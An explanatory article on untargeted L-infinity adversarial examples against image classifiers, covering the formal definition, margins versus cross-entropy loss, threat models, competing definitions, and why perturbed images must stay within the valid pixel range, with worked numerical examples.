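# Untargeted L-infinity adversarial examples against image classifiers: the definition and the valid-pixel-range constraint

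## How can a change too small to see make an image classifier fail?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label, such as "panda" or "school bus", from a fixed list. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio define an adversarial example as an input modified very slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The modification is often so subtle that a human observer does not notice it.

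The best-known demonstration is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015). The researchers ran a photograph of a panda through GoogLeNet, a neural network for recognising objects, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then added a faint pattern that looks like coloured static, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A person sees the same panda in both images. The network's top label for the pattern alone was "nematode", with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern was not a hidden image of a gibbon.

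Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they produced a nearly identical image that the network got wrong. They had expected the opposite, because a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what it shows, so a network that recognises an image ought to recognise nearly identical ones too.

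The effect is not limited to GoogLeNet, which is long out of date. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) describes repeating the attack on SqueezeNet, an 18-layer network, using demonstration code that ships with a commercial software package. After a change too small for the eye to detect, SqueezeNet classified an image of a golden retriever as a "cabbage butterfly". The only significant edit to the code was replacing "great white shark" with the butterfly's name.

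### Images as lists of numbers

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each colour pixel consists of three numbers, called pixel values, for its red, green and blue brightness. Stanford's *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture from the university's computer vision course, describes an image as an array of whole numbers from 0 to 255. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, and one of 800 by 600 pixels has 1,440,000. Listed in a fixed order, an image's d pixel values are the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space, so changing the image moves the point.

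A classifier is a function that takes the list x of d numbers and returns K scores, z_1(x) to z_K(x), one for each class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score.

The simplest such function multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. Stanford's lecture uses an example image with four pixel values, 56, 231, 24 and 2, and the classes cat, dog and ship. The weights for the cat class are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and adding a constant of 1.1 to the sum gives a cat score of −96.8. The dog class has its own weights, which give 437.9, the highest of the three scores, so the predicted label is "dog". A deep network such as GoogLeNet stacks many layers of sums like these with simple non-linear steps in between, but it also takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each class.

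Researchers often use three collections of labelled images. MNIST has greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each and ten classes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that includes the panda and the retriever. Researchers usually train on more than a million of its photographs, in 1,000 classes.

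### From scores to loss, and from loss to gradient

Raw scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. To read them as probabilities, practitioners apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p_k(x) = exp(z_k(x)) / (exp(z_1(x)) + … + exp(z_K(x)))

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a score of 3.2 for "cat", and 5.1 and −1.7 for two other classes. Softmax takes the exponentials of the scores, which are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and divides each by their sum to get probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. This preserves the order of the scores, so the predicted label stays the same, and in this case it is wrong. The percentages in the panda demonstration are also softmax probabilities. They reflect how far one score is above the others, and can have little to do with the chance that the label is correct, as when the classifier labelled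 a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

The usual measure of how badly a classifier does on one image is the cross-entropy loss. With y for the true label, it is

L(x, y) = −log p_y(x)

where the logarithm is the natural one. For the cat above, the loss is −log 0.13 = 2.04. It falls towards zero as the probability of the true class approaches 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A classifier that gives ten classes equal scores has a loss of log 10, about 2.3. For the panda the loss started at −log 0.577, or 0.55. After the change, "panda" had at most the 0.7% that "gibbon" left over, which puts the loss at 4.96 or more.

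An attacker can find a tiny change that makes the classifier fail by using the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The gradient has d numbers, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases and the others stay fixed. The loss therefore rises if the attacker slightly brightens where the number is positive or darkens where it is negative.

Computing the gradient takes little extra machinery beyond back-propagation, the procedure already used to train networks. During training, back-propagation finds how the loss responds to each of the network's weights, and developers adjust the weights to lower the loss. The same procedure can find how the loss responds to each pixel value in the image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes keeping the weights fixed and changing the image to generate pictures that score highly for a chosen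 class. An attacker changes the image to raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda pattern by moving every pixel value by the same tiny amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and named this the fast gradient sign method.

### Why tiny changes add up

The toy cat classifier computes its score by weighting four pixel values by 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. Raising the first, third and fourth values by one unit and lowering the second by one unit all increase the score, for a total of 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 2.0 = 2.8. This increase is small because there are only four values. With d values and weights of average magnitude m, changing each value by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε × m × d. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the largest change to any single value stays at ε regardless of image size, while the effect on the score grows in proportion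 to the number of values. In a large image, individually negligible changes can therefore add up to a large shift in the output.

Random noise of the same strength shifts the score far less, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. If the weights are of similar size and each pixel value moves up or down by ε at random, the score typically shifts by about ε × m × √d. The coordinated change shifts it √d times as much, which is about 55 times for an image with 3,072 values and 1,200 times for one with 1,440,000.

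In experiments on MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues scaled the pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable. The classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes computed for a particular network reduced its accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of only about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in two small networks with hidden layers. A classifier can therefore look very stable when tested with random noise and still fail on every image that an attacker prepares.

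Adding up the effects of the small pixel changes gives an exact answer only for a linear classifier, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and altering the images raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The alterations were large enough to see, though people could still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks inherit this weakness, because designers build them from components that behave almost linearly and are therefore easier to train. Early explanations had instead blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, and Szegedy and colleagues had pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets in the space of images, hard to hit by random sampling. The best evidence for the linear account is that a method that treats a deep network as linear works so well at finding changes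 that fool it. This makes it likely that the networks are close to linear over such short distances, but it does not rule out other causes.

### What the attacker knows and may change

Whether a classifier withstands an attack depends on the attacker, so researchers state a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and may change. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the United States' standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of learning at which they occur. The stage matters because, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a defence against one kind of attacker need not stop another. Tampering with the training data corrupts the classifier itself, while an adversarial example changes only the picture given to a trained classifier.

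An attacker with white-box access can read the network's weights and so compute its gradients exactly. The panda and golden retriever examples both used white-box access. An attacker with black-box access, like an ordinary customer of an online service, can only submit images and see the labels or scores it returns. Such an attacker can still use two methods.

An attacker who can't see a network's weights can estimate the gradient by slightly changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the score changes. This simple method takes about 3,000 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and well over a million for a large photograph. The attacker can also train a substitute network, attack it with full access, and hope that the resulting image fools the real target too. When Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, images built against one linear classifier fooled a second linear classifier 87.1%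 of the time, but fooled a network with two hidden layers only 35.9% of the time. Keeping the weights secret therefore offers only partial protection.

Tests of robustness commonly assume a white-box attacker, because if no permitted change to an image makes the classifier fail, it doesn't matter what the attacker knows. The attacker may also be unable to edit the image file. OpenAI describes adversarial images that still fooled a classifier after being printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a smartphone; one of them led the classifier to label a washer as a "safe". A classifier's results against attacks that edit pixel values directly don't show how it will do against attacks that must survive a printer and a camera, or vice versa.

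The definition must limit which changes an attacker can make. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the panda photograph with a photograph of a gibbon, and the classifier would be right to return "gibbon". "Too small to see" is not precise enough to serve as the limit, because what a person can see varies with the person, the screen and the time spent looking, and no program can check it. Two laboratories could run the same attack on the same network and disagree about whether it had succeeded. The problem is worse for a claim that a classifier is safe, because that claim covers every permitted image and has no definite meaning until someone specifies which images are permitted.

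Researchers can replace "too small to see" with a number in two ways. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that produced an error and reported its size. The alternative is to fix the size in advance and ask whether any change within it produces an error. This gives a yes-or-no answer for each image, but the answer holds only for the set of changes the researcher chose. Zhao grants that such a set is not a complete theory of what looks similar to people, but defends it because it makes the attacker's power "explicit and reproducible". A common choice is to cap the change to every pixel value at the same amount and count any wrong label as a failure. The images that cause such failures are untargeted L-infinity adversarial examples.

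## What exactly counts as an untargeted L-infinity adversarial example?

The usual definition places three conditions on an altered image. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, write them on a single line. Let x be the clean image, meaning the unaltered picture from which the search starts, let y be its true label, and let ε (epsilon) be the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Suppose the classifier labels x correctly. Then an image x′ is an untargeted L-infinity adversarial example for x if

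1. argmax_k z_k(x′) ≠ y
2. ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε
3. x′ ∈ [0,1]^d

Condition 1 requires the predicted label to differ from y. The predicted label is argmax_k z_k(x′), the class with the highest score, where z_k(x′) is, as before, the classifier's score for class k. Any wrong label counts, so a panda could be classified as "gibbon" or "school bus". In a targeted attack, the attacker must obtain one particular wrong label chosen in advance.

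Condition 2 limits the perturbation x′ − x, a list of d differences, one for each pixel value. The L-infinity norm of this list is its largest entry, ignoring signs:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = max_i |x′_i − x_i|

The norm doesn't add the differences up, so changing every pixel value by ε costs no more than changing one of them by ε.

Condition 3 keeps all d pixel values of x′ between 0 and 1, the range after rescaling from 0 to 255. Andriushchenko and colleagues include it so that x′ is an image. The points that meet conditions 2 and 3 form the feasible set of x.

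Take an image with only three pixel values, (0.02, 0.50, 0.97), and let ε be 0.10. The point (0.00, 0.60, 1.00) is feasible because its values have moved by 0.02, 0.10 and 0.03. The point (0.02, 0.61, 0.97) is infeasible because one value has moved by 0.11, even though its total change is smaller than the first point's. The point (−0.05, 0.50, 0.97) is also infeasible because pixel values can't be negative. A feasible point is an adversarial example only if the classifier mislabels it, and a point that one network mislabels may be classified correctly by another.

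An image can meet all three conditions whether or not it was computed with gradients, anyone intended to fool the classifier, or a person could see the change. For example, a feasible image that the classifier gets wrong meets the definition even if sensor noise produced it.

### The margin

The margin of a point is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x′) = z_y(x′) − max_{k≠y} z_k(x′)

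A negative margin means that some wrong class has overtaken the true one. The clean image x therefore has an adversarial example exactly when

min m(x′) < 0, taken over all x′ in the feasible set.

If the minimum margin is negative, the point that attains it is an adversarial example. Conversely, any adversarial example has a negative margin, so the minimum is negative too. A minimum always exists because the feasible set is closed and bounded and a network's scores vary continuously with the pixel values.

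The margin is more useful than the label for guiding a search. Most small changes leave the label at "panda", so the attacker can't tell from the label which changes help, but can see from the margin whether the lead of "panda" over the other classes has shrunk. Andriushchenko and colleagues use a search that lowers the margin.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, prove that the two formulations are equivalent for any classifier, linear or not. They also split the problem by class, so that the attacker minimises z_y − z_j over the allowed changes for each wrong class j and keeps the lowest result. If class j scores higher than the true class, the predicted label is wrong, even if a third class scores higher than both.

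A margin of exactly zero is a tie. Robey and colleagues count a tie as correct in their statement, but their proof covers only margins strictly above or below zero. Software commonly breaks ties by returning the first tied class in its list, so the same tie could be an error for one true class and not for another. Exact ties are rare when a program computes scores to many digits, and counting them as correct makes "negative margin" and "error" mean the same thing. Anyone proving that an image is safe should still require a minimum margin above zero, so that the tie-breaking rule doesn't matter.

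### Why a higher loss is not the same as an error

Many attacks raise the cross-entropy loss instead of lowering the margin. The loss depends only on the probability of the true class. Whether the label is correct also depends on how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Suppose class 1 is the true one and two feasible points have these probabilities:

| Point | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 | Loss | Label |
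|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | correct |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | wrong |

An attacker who looks for the highest loss chooses A over B and misses the adversarial example.

Even a linear classifier with one pixel value can behave like this. Let the clean value be 0.5, let ε be 0.1, and write u for the change to the pixel. Take the scores

z_1 = −0.857 − 0.589u
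z_2 = −0.949 − 2.554u
z_3 = −2.100 + 8.959u

At u = 0 the probabilities are about 0.45, 0.41 and 0.13, so the classifier labels the clean image correctly. Brightening the pixel to 0.6 gives point A, and darkening it to 0.4 gives point B. The loss is highest at A, so an attacker who maximises it perfectly ends at a correctly labelled image. The gradient at the clean image also points towards A. Minimising the margin instead leads to B, which is misclassified. Softmax divides every exponential by the same total, so the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The margin is therefore log(0.40/0.30) = 0.29 at A and log(0.45/0.50) = −0.11 at B.

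If the cross-entropy loss is below log 2, about 0.69, the true class has more than half of the probability, so the predicted label is correct. With K classes, if the loss is above log K, the true class has a probability below 1/K, so some other class has a higher probability and the label is wrong. Between these two values, the label can be right or wrong. This range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 with ten classes, and from 0.69 to 6.91 with 1,000. With two classes the range disappears, and raising the loss is the same as lowering the margin.

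Robey and colleagues use a many-class example, repeated in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), to show that a correctly classified point can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. At the first point, the classifier gives each of K classes a probability near 1/K, with the true class very slightly ahead. At the second, it splits nearly all the probability between the true class and one rival, with the rival slightly ahead. For 1,000 classes and a lead of 0.0002, the loss is 6.81 at the correctly classified point and 0.69 at the misclassified one.

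They also construct a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes. The permitted point with the highest loss, 0.97, is classified correctly, while another with a loss of 0.92 is misclassified. This example limits the L2 norm of the change, which is its straight-line length. If each input may instead change by up to the same amount, as under L-infinity, maximising the loss does find an error. However, the one-pixel classifier above shows that maximising the loss can also miss an error under L-infinity.

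A search that maximises the loss and finds no error doesn't show that there are no errors. Robey and colleagues conclude that substituting the loss "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of trained classifiers, which is too strong if it covers every use of the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argue in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that a network with a small loss at every allowed point has no adversarial examples, and this is true if the loss is below log 2 at each point.

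Examples like these cannot show how often loss-based attacks miss errors in real networks. Robey and colleagues built an attack based on the margin and compared it with AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, on leading robust classifiers for CIFAR-10. Their attack matched AutoAttack's results and ran 5.11 times faster on average. Using the margin therefore saved time but did not reveal many errors that AutoAttack had missed.

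### The smallest change that is enough

Instead of fixing ε, one can ask how far the nearest error is. Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, look for the smallest perturbation that gives a negative margin and leaves all pixel values between 0 and 1. Write r(x) for its size:

r(x) = min ‖x′ − x‖∞, taken over all x′ in [0,1]^d with m(x′) < 0

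An image x has an adversarial example at a given ε exactly when ε ≥ r(x), where r(x) is the L-infinity distance from x to the nearest wrongly labelled valid image. The feasible set includes that nearest image when ε is at least r(x), and contains no wrongly labelled image when ε is smaller. Raising ε only adds images to the feasible set, so if x has an adversarial example at one ε, it has one at every larger ε.

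In the one-pixel classifier, class 2 overtakes the true class once the pixel darkens by slightly more than 0.046. Brightening the pixel changes the prediction only beyond 0.130, where class 3 takes over. The image therefore has an adversarial example at ε = 0.05 but not at ε = 0.04. An attacker who maximises the loss brightens the pixel and finds no adversarial example until ε passes 0.130, almost three times the smallest change that would work.

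If pixel values can be any real number, the point at the threshold of exactly 0.046… is a tie, and there are errors arbitrarily close to it but no nearest error. A stored image has 256 possible levels per pixel value, so the number of possible images is finite and a nearest error exists whenever there is any error.

For a linear classifier with two classes, whose label depends on the sign of w·x + b, the distance has a formula. Zhao derives it for a whole family of norms, and for L-infinity it is

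r(x) = |w·x + b| / (|w_1| + … + |w_d|)

The numerator is how far the score must move to change sign. The denominator is how far the score moves per unit of ε when every pixel value changes in the direction that pushes the score toward zero. The denominator is usually large for a large image, so the distance can be tiny. The formula ignores the valid pixel range, and enforcing that range can increase the distance but never reduce it.

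Deep networks have no such formula. Pintor and colleagues point out that the search may end at a local solution, which is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. An adversarial example found this way therefore shows only that r(x) is at most the size of its perturbation, and a failed search doesn't show that r(x) is larger than the perturbations the search allowed.

Both forms remain in use because they suit different purposes. Once Pintor and colleagues have a distance for every test image, they can calculate the accuracy under attack at any ε without rerunning the attack. If three images have distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, the attack succeeds on two of them at ε = 0.03. The fixed form gives the accuracy at only one ε, but it often takes less work. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that a black-box attacker needs many more queries to look for minimal changes than to look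 for any error within a given limit.

### True label or original prediction?

Condition 1 compares the new label with y, the true label of the clean image. Other definitions compare it with something else. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the literature into three groups:

- *Prediction change:* the classifier's label for x′ differs from its label for x.
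- *Corrupted instance:* the label for x′ differs from the true label of x.
- *Error region:* the label for x′ differs from the true label of x′ itself.

The definition in *Square Attack* uses the corrupted-instance comparison. It can give a different answer from prediction change only if the classifier was wrong to begin with, and even then the two sometimes agree. Suppose the picture shows a cat:

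| Label before | Label after | Has the prediction changed? | Is the new label wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog | yes | yes |
| dog | cat | yes | no |
| dog | dog | no | yes |
| dog | ship | yes | yes |

In the second row the perturbation has repaired a mistake, and a test for prediction change would still record a successful attack.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it alone guarantees that the classifier is wrong about x′. They show how far the definitions can diverge with a rule that answers "true" when every item on a list of yes/no inputs is "yes". The learned rule's list may differ from the correct rule's, and an attacker may flip inputs. If both lists contain the same 20 items, the learned rule is perfect and no number of flips can make it err. Yet about ten flips on average change its prediction, so measuring prediction change understates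 its robustness. If the learned list has 100 items and the correct one has five, measuring prediction change overstates the learned rule's robustness, because changing its prediction takes about 50 flips on average while causing an error takes at most six on average.

These results concern random strings of yes/no inputs and do not carry over directly to photographs. Diochnos and colleagues state that all three definitions agree when the classifier is right about x and x′ has the same true label as x. They accept that both assumptions can hold for images that look alike to people.

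The error-region definition is also hard to apply in practice because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, researchers usually have no labels for perturbed images. A test set supplies the label y for the clean image, so a program can automatically compare the classifier's prediction on each altered image with y. This comparison assumes that a change of at most ε never alters what the picture shows.

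Some definitions make that assumption a condition. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires x and x′ to belong to the same class according to a "ground truth" function, interpreted as how a human would classify them. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) likewise excludes any perturbation that changes the true label. This definition is more accurate, but nobody has a program that computes the ground truth, so an automated test must use the clean image's label instead.

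### When the clean image is already wrong

If the classifier gets the clean image x wrong, x itself meets all three numbered conditions, because it is within ε of itself. Pintor and colleagues call this solution trivial because the smallest sufficient perturbation is zero. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* counts the zero perturbation as adversarial. Robey and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the classifier to label the clean image correctly, and the *Square Attack* definition also describes the attacker's goal as changing a correctly predicted class.

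It is better to exclude images that the classifier already gets wrong. A mistake on an unmodified photograph is not evidence of sensitivity to small changes, and calling it adversarial confuses two different faults. Requiring the classifier to label the original image correctly also removes most of the dispute about prediction change, because only the first row of the cat table meets this requirement, and both tests give the same answer there.

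Reported percentages depend on whether they include images the classifier already gets wrong. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 45 of those 90. The attack's success rate is 50%, but the classifier fails on 55 of the 100 images, because it already got ten wrong. Robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier gets right at every feasible point, is at most 45%. When Kurakin and colleagues measured how many adversarial images no longer fool the classifier after being printed and photographed, they counted only those whose clean version it had classified correctly.

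*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises the question of whether a misclassified image x is an adversarial example relative to a close neighbour that the classifier gets right. It is, provided the neighbour has the same true label and x lies in the neighbour's feasible set. "Adversarial" describes a relation between two images, so the same image can be the clean one in one pair and the altered one in another.

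The original prediction is still useful when no true label is available, as with a photograph a customer has just uploaded. Zhao defines adversarial examples by the true label, but defines a robustness certificate, a proof covering every allowed change, by the original prediction. Such a certificate proves that the prediction stays the same. It can hold even for a classifier that labels a cat "dog" throughout the feasible set, so proving that an image has no adversarial example also requires checking that the original prediction is correct.

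### Attempts that fail

Researchers also disagree about whether an adversarial example must fool the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues call every image they generate an "adversarial image", although they warn that none of their methods guarantees an error. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used the word this way. They reported that a network trained on MNIST misclassified 89.4% of their "adversarial examples", so they also applied the term to the 10.6% it classified correctly.

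*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview by the researcher who coined the term, defends this usage, in which an adversarial example is an input that someone *intends* the classifier to get wrong. If success were part of the definition, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%, and no one could use it to compare classifiers. The overview also doesn't require the perturbation to be small, and acknowledges that the field has no standard definition. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know, instead requires the input to cause an incorrect answer.

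The L-infinity definition has to require that the attack succeeds, meaning that the classifier gets the changed image wrong. Researchers try to prove claims of the form "this image has no adversarial example within ε", which are true of some images and false of others. If failed attempts counted as adversarial examples, the claim would be false for every image, since anyone can make a feasible change intending to fool the classifier. To keep the convenience of the overview's definition, one can speak of attacked images and report the share that the classifier gets wrong. In older papers, "accuracy on adversarial examples" nearly always means accuracy on attacked images.

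### How the formulation arose

The three conditions did not appear together. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues posed a minimum-norm problem: find the smallest perturbation r, measured by the L2 norm, such that the classifier gives x + r a chosen label l and x + r stays in [0,1]^m, where m is the number of pixel values. This formulation already included the pixel range, but it set no limit on the perturbation's size and required a chosen label rather than accepting any wrong one. In their best-known figure, for example, the altered images all received the label "ostrich". To find the nearest error of any kind, an attacker would have to solve the problem for each wrong label and keep the smallest perturbation.

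Goodfellow and colleagues measured a perturbation by its largest change to any single value, instead of by its L2 norm, and fixed the size of that change, ε, in advance. They argued that an image with 8 bits per value discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes below that. This argument requires a separate limit on every value, which the L-infinity norm provides. It does not justify the ε of 0.25 that they used on MNIST, which is about 64 times the precision of the data. They justified that value by saying that MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits. Their fast gradient sign method is untargeted because it raises the loss of the true class without aiming for a particular wrong class. Its formula does not keep the result within the valid pixel range.

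Mądry and colleagues moved from individual attacks to a requirement on the classifier. They introduced a set S of allowed perturbations and wrote the goal of training as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, δ for a perturbation and E for the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's. Problems of this form have a long history in robust optimisation, which Mądry and colleagues trace back to Wald. The change of form matters because a classifier that withstands one known attack may fall to the next, whereas a small inner maximum covers every attack that stays within S. They used the L-infinity ball for S and described broader notions of similarity as an important direction for future work.

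Their formula again leaves out the pixel range, although Kurakin and colleagues had restored it a year earlier by clipping each value both to within ε of the original and to between 0 and 255. The *Square Attack* definition lists the pixel range as a separate condition. Zhao's 2026 textbook-style definition mentions only the norm, the radius and the label, so, read literally, it allows pixel values below the valid minimum.

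## Why must the altered image stay within the valid pixel range?

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value in one byte, as an integer from 0 (darkest) to 255 (brightest), so nobody can save or upload a picture with a value of −5 or 263. A list of d numbers that includes −5 is a point in d-dimensional space but not an image, so a classifier that mislabels it has not failed to recognise an image.

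Neural networks don't enforce the pixel range. A network computes scores from whatever numbers it receives, even a pixel value of −5. An attack that works on the numbers directly can therefore produce wrong labels with inputs that aren't valid images. The problem appears when somebody saves the result as a picture. Suppose the attack adds 8 to a white pixel, raising it from 255 to 263. Some programs replace 263 with 255, the nearest value they can store. Others keep only the last eight binary digits and store 263 as 7, which is almost black. Either way, the classifier later receives a different input from the one it misclassified. In the second case, the pixel has changed by 248, or 31 times an ε of 8.

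Some systems accept arrays of decimal numbers instead of image files, so an attacker could send them an out-of-range pixel value such as 1.08. A developer who worries about such inputs may include them in the threat model. But rejecting them takes only a simple range check, which is far easier than making a network robust, and a classifier that mislabels them may still be reliable on every valid image.

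### The feasible set is a box

The limit on the perturbation and the limit on the range both apply to one pixel value at a time. The first requires x′_i to lie between x_i − ε and x_i + ε, and the second requires it to lie between 0 and 1. A value meets both requirements exactly when

max(0, x_i − ε) ≤ x′_i ≤ min(1, x_i + ε)

The feasible set contains every list of d numbers with one number from each of these intervals. The epsilon ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε centred on the clean image, and the valid range is a larger cube. Their overlap is a box whose sides can differ in length. The attacker can choose each pixel value independently, unlike under norms that limit the total change.

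With ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, the intervals are as follows:

| Clean value | Ignoring the range | Feasible values | Whole numbers available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 to 8 | 0 to 8 | 9 |
| 3 | −5 to 11 | 0 to 11 | 12 |
| 128 | 120 to 136 | 120 to 136 | 17 |
| 250 | 242 to 258 | 242 to 255 | 14 |
| 255 | 247 to 263 | 247 to 255 | 9 |

With a perturbation limit of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the valid pixel range doesn't further restrict pixels with clean values from 8 to 247. Closer to either end of the scale, the interval of allowed values gets shorter, down to half its full length for a pixel that is exactly black or exactly white. The set of allowed images always includes the clean image.

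The corners of the box matter most to an attacker. Andriushchenko and colleagues observe that successful L-infinity perturbations usually change every pixel value by the full ε, up or down. Their search therefore repeatedly picks a square patch of the image and tries moving all the values in each colour channel of the patch up together or down together. They add that the valid range prevents some values from changing by the full ε. With ε = 8, a pixel value of 250 can fall by 8 but rise by only 5, so the corner of the box is closer to the clean image in that direction than the corner of the cube.

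The valid pixel range also limits how large ε can usefully be. PyTorch's tutorial on adversarial examples limits ε to 1 because its data run from 0 to 1. At ε = 1, each pixel can take any value in that range, so every valid image is allowed and increasing ε further has no effect. Without the range constraint, the set of allowed points would keep growing as ε increased.

### Photographs lose little and digits lose a lot

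The constraint removes more of the allowed changes when more pixels lie near black or white. Without it, each pixel value can move within an interval of length 2ε. Suppose an image's pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A value at a distance t from one end, with t smaller than ε, loses ε − t of its interval. Averaged over all values and both ends, the loss is ε², which is a share of ε/2. With ε = 8/255, that share is 1.6%, and only about 6% of the pixel values lose any of their interval. Real photographs are less evenly spread. An overexposed sky or a black studio background can put a large part of the picture at one end of the scale, where every pixel keeps only half its interval.

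MNIST is the extreme case. Its images are almost binary, with white strokes on a black background and a few grey pixels along the edges, and researchers usually attack them with a much larger ε. At ε = 0.3, the valid range limits a black pixel to values from 0 to 0.3 instead of −0.3 to 0.3, and a white pixel to values from 0.7 to 1 instead of 0.7 to 1.3. If all 784 pixels of a digit were exactly black or white, the valid images would fill only 1/2^784 of the L-infinity cube's volume, or about one part in 10^236.

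That fraction overstates how much the constraint limits an attacker, who doesn't need most of the cube. The constraint matters only where it stops a pixel from changing in the direction that makes misclassification more likely. A black pixel, for example, can brighten by the full ε but can't darken at all. If the directions the attacker wanted were unrelated to the pixels' colours, the range would block about half of the changes on an image containing only pure black and pure white pixels.

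### An example in which the range decides the answer

Suppose a linear classifier with two classes takes three pixel values and computes the score w·x + b, where w = (2, −3, 1) and b = 2.8. It predicts the true class when the score is positive. The clean image x = (0.02, 0.98, 0.50) has a score of 0.04 − 2.94 + 0.50 + 2.80 = 0.40, so the classifier labels it correctly. With ε = 0.1, an attacker lowers the score by darkening the first and third pixels, which have positive weights, and brightening the second, which has a negative weight.

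| Pixel | Weight | Clean value | Change ignoring the range | Fall in score | Change within the range | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.98 | +0.10 | 0.30 | +0.02 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | | 0.60 | | 0.20 |

An attacker who ignores the range reaches the point (−0.08, 1.08, 0.40), where the score is −0.20, and reports a misclassification. Within the range, the lowest score is 0.20, at (0, 1, 0.40). The classifier labels every feasible image correctly, so the original image has no adversarial example at ε = 0.1.

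The same reasoning gives the lowest score of any linear classifier over the feasible set:

min score = w·x + b − (|w_1| a_1 + … + |w_d| a_d)

where a_i is the distance that pixel i can move in the harmful direction:

- a_i = min(ε, x_i) if w_i is positive
- a_i = min(ε, 1 − x_i) if w_i is negative

A pixel with zero weight contributes nothing. The formula is exact because each term depends on only one pixel, and the attacker can set each pixel independently. Without the pixel-range constraint, every a_i equals ε, and the total fall is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With more than two classes, the formula applies to the true class's lead over each wrong class, and the lowest result is the minimum margin.

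In the formula, the valid range shortens a_i only if pixel i is already within ε of the value that is worst for the true class. In the example, the first pixel has a positive weight and is nearly black, and the second has a negative weight and is nearly white, so the attacker can't darken the first or brighten the second by much. If both weights had their signs flipped, with b adjusted to keep the clean score at 0.40, the attacker would brighten the first pixel and darken the second. The range would not limit either change, so both pixels could move by the full 0.1 and the score would fall by 0.60. A correctly classified image probably has more pixels at values that favour the true class than at values that count against it, so on MNIST the range may well block fewer than half of the useful changes.

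The constraint can also greatly increase the distance to the nearest error. Without it, the score in the example reaches zero at ε = 0.40/6, or about 0.067. With it, the first two pixels reach the limits of the range after moving 0.02 each, which lowers the score by 0.10 in total. The third pixel has a weight of 1, so it must move 0.30 to remove the remaining 0.30, and the score reaches zero only at ε = 0.30. If b is 3.1 instead of 2.8, no valid image gets a negative score, since the lowest possible score is 0.1, at the image (0, 1, 0). The formula without the range would still give a distance of about 0.117 to the nearest error.

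### What goes wrong when an evaluation leaves the range out

An attack that ignores the valid pixel range searches a larger set of points, so it can find misclassified points that are not valid images. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 clean images correctly and an attack reports errors for 50 of those 90, giving a robust accuracy of 40%. If the only errors for eight of those 50 images are at points outside the range, the classifier withstands the attack on 48 images, and the evaluation has understated its robust accuracy by eight percentage points. The attack also looks stronger than one that stays within the range.

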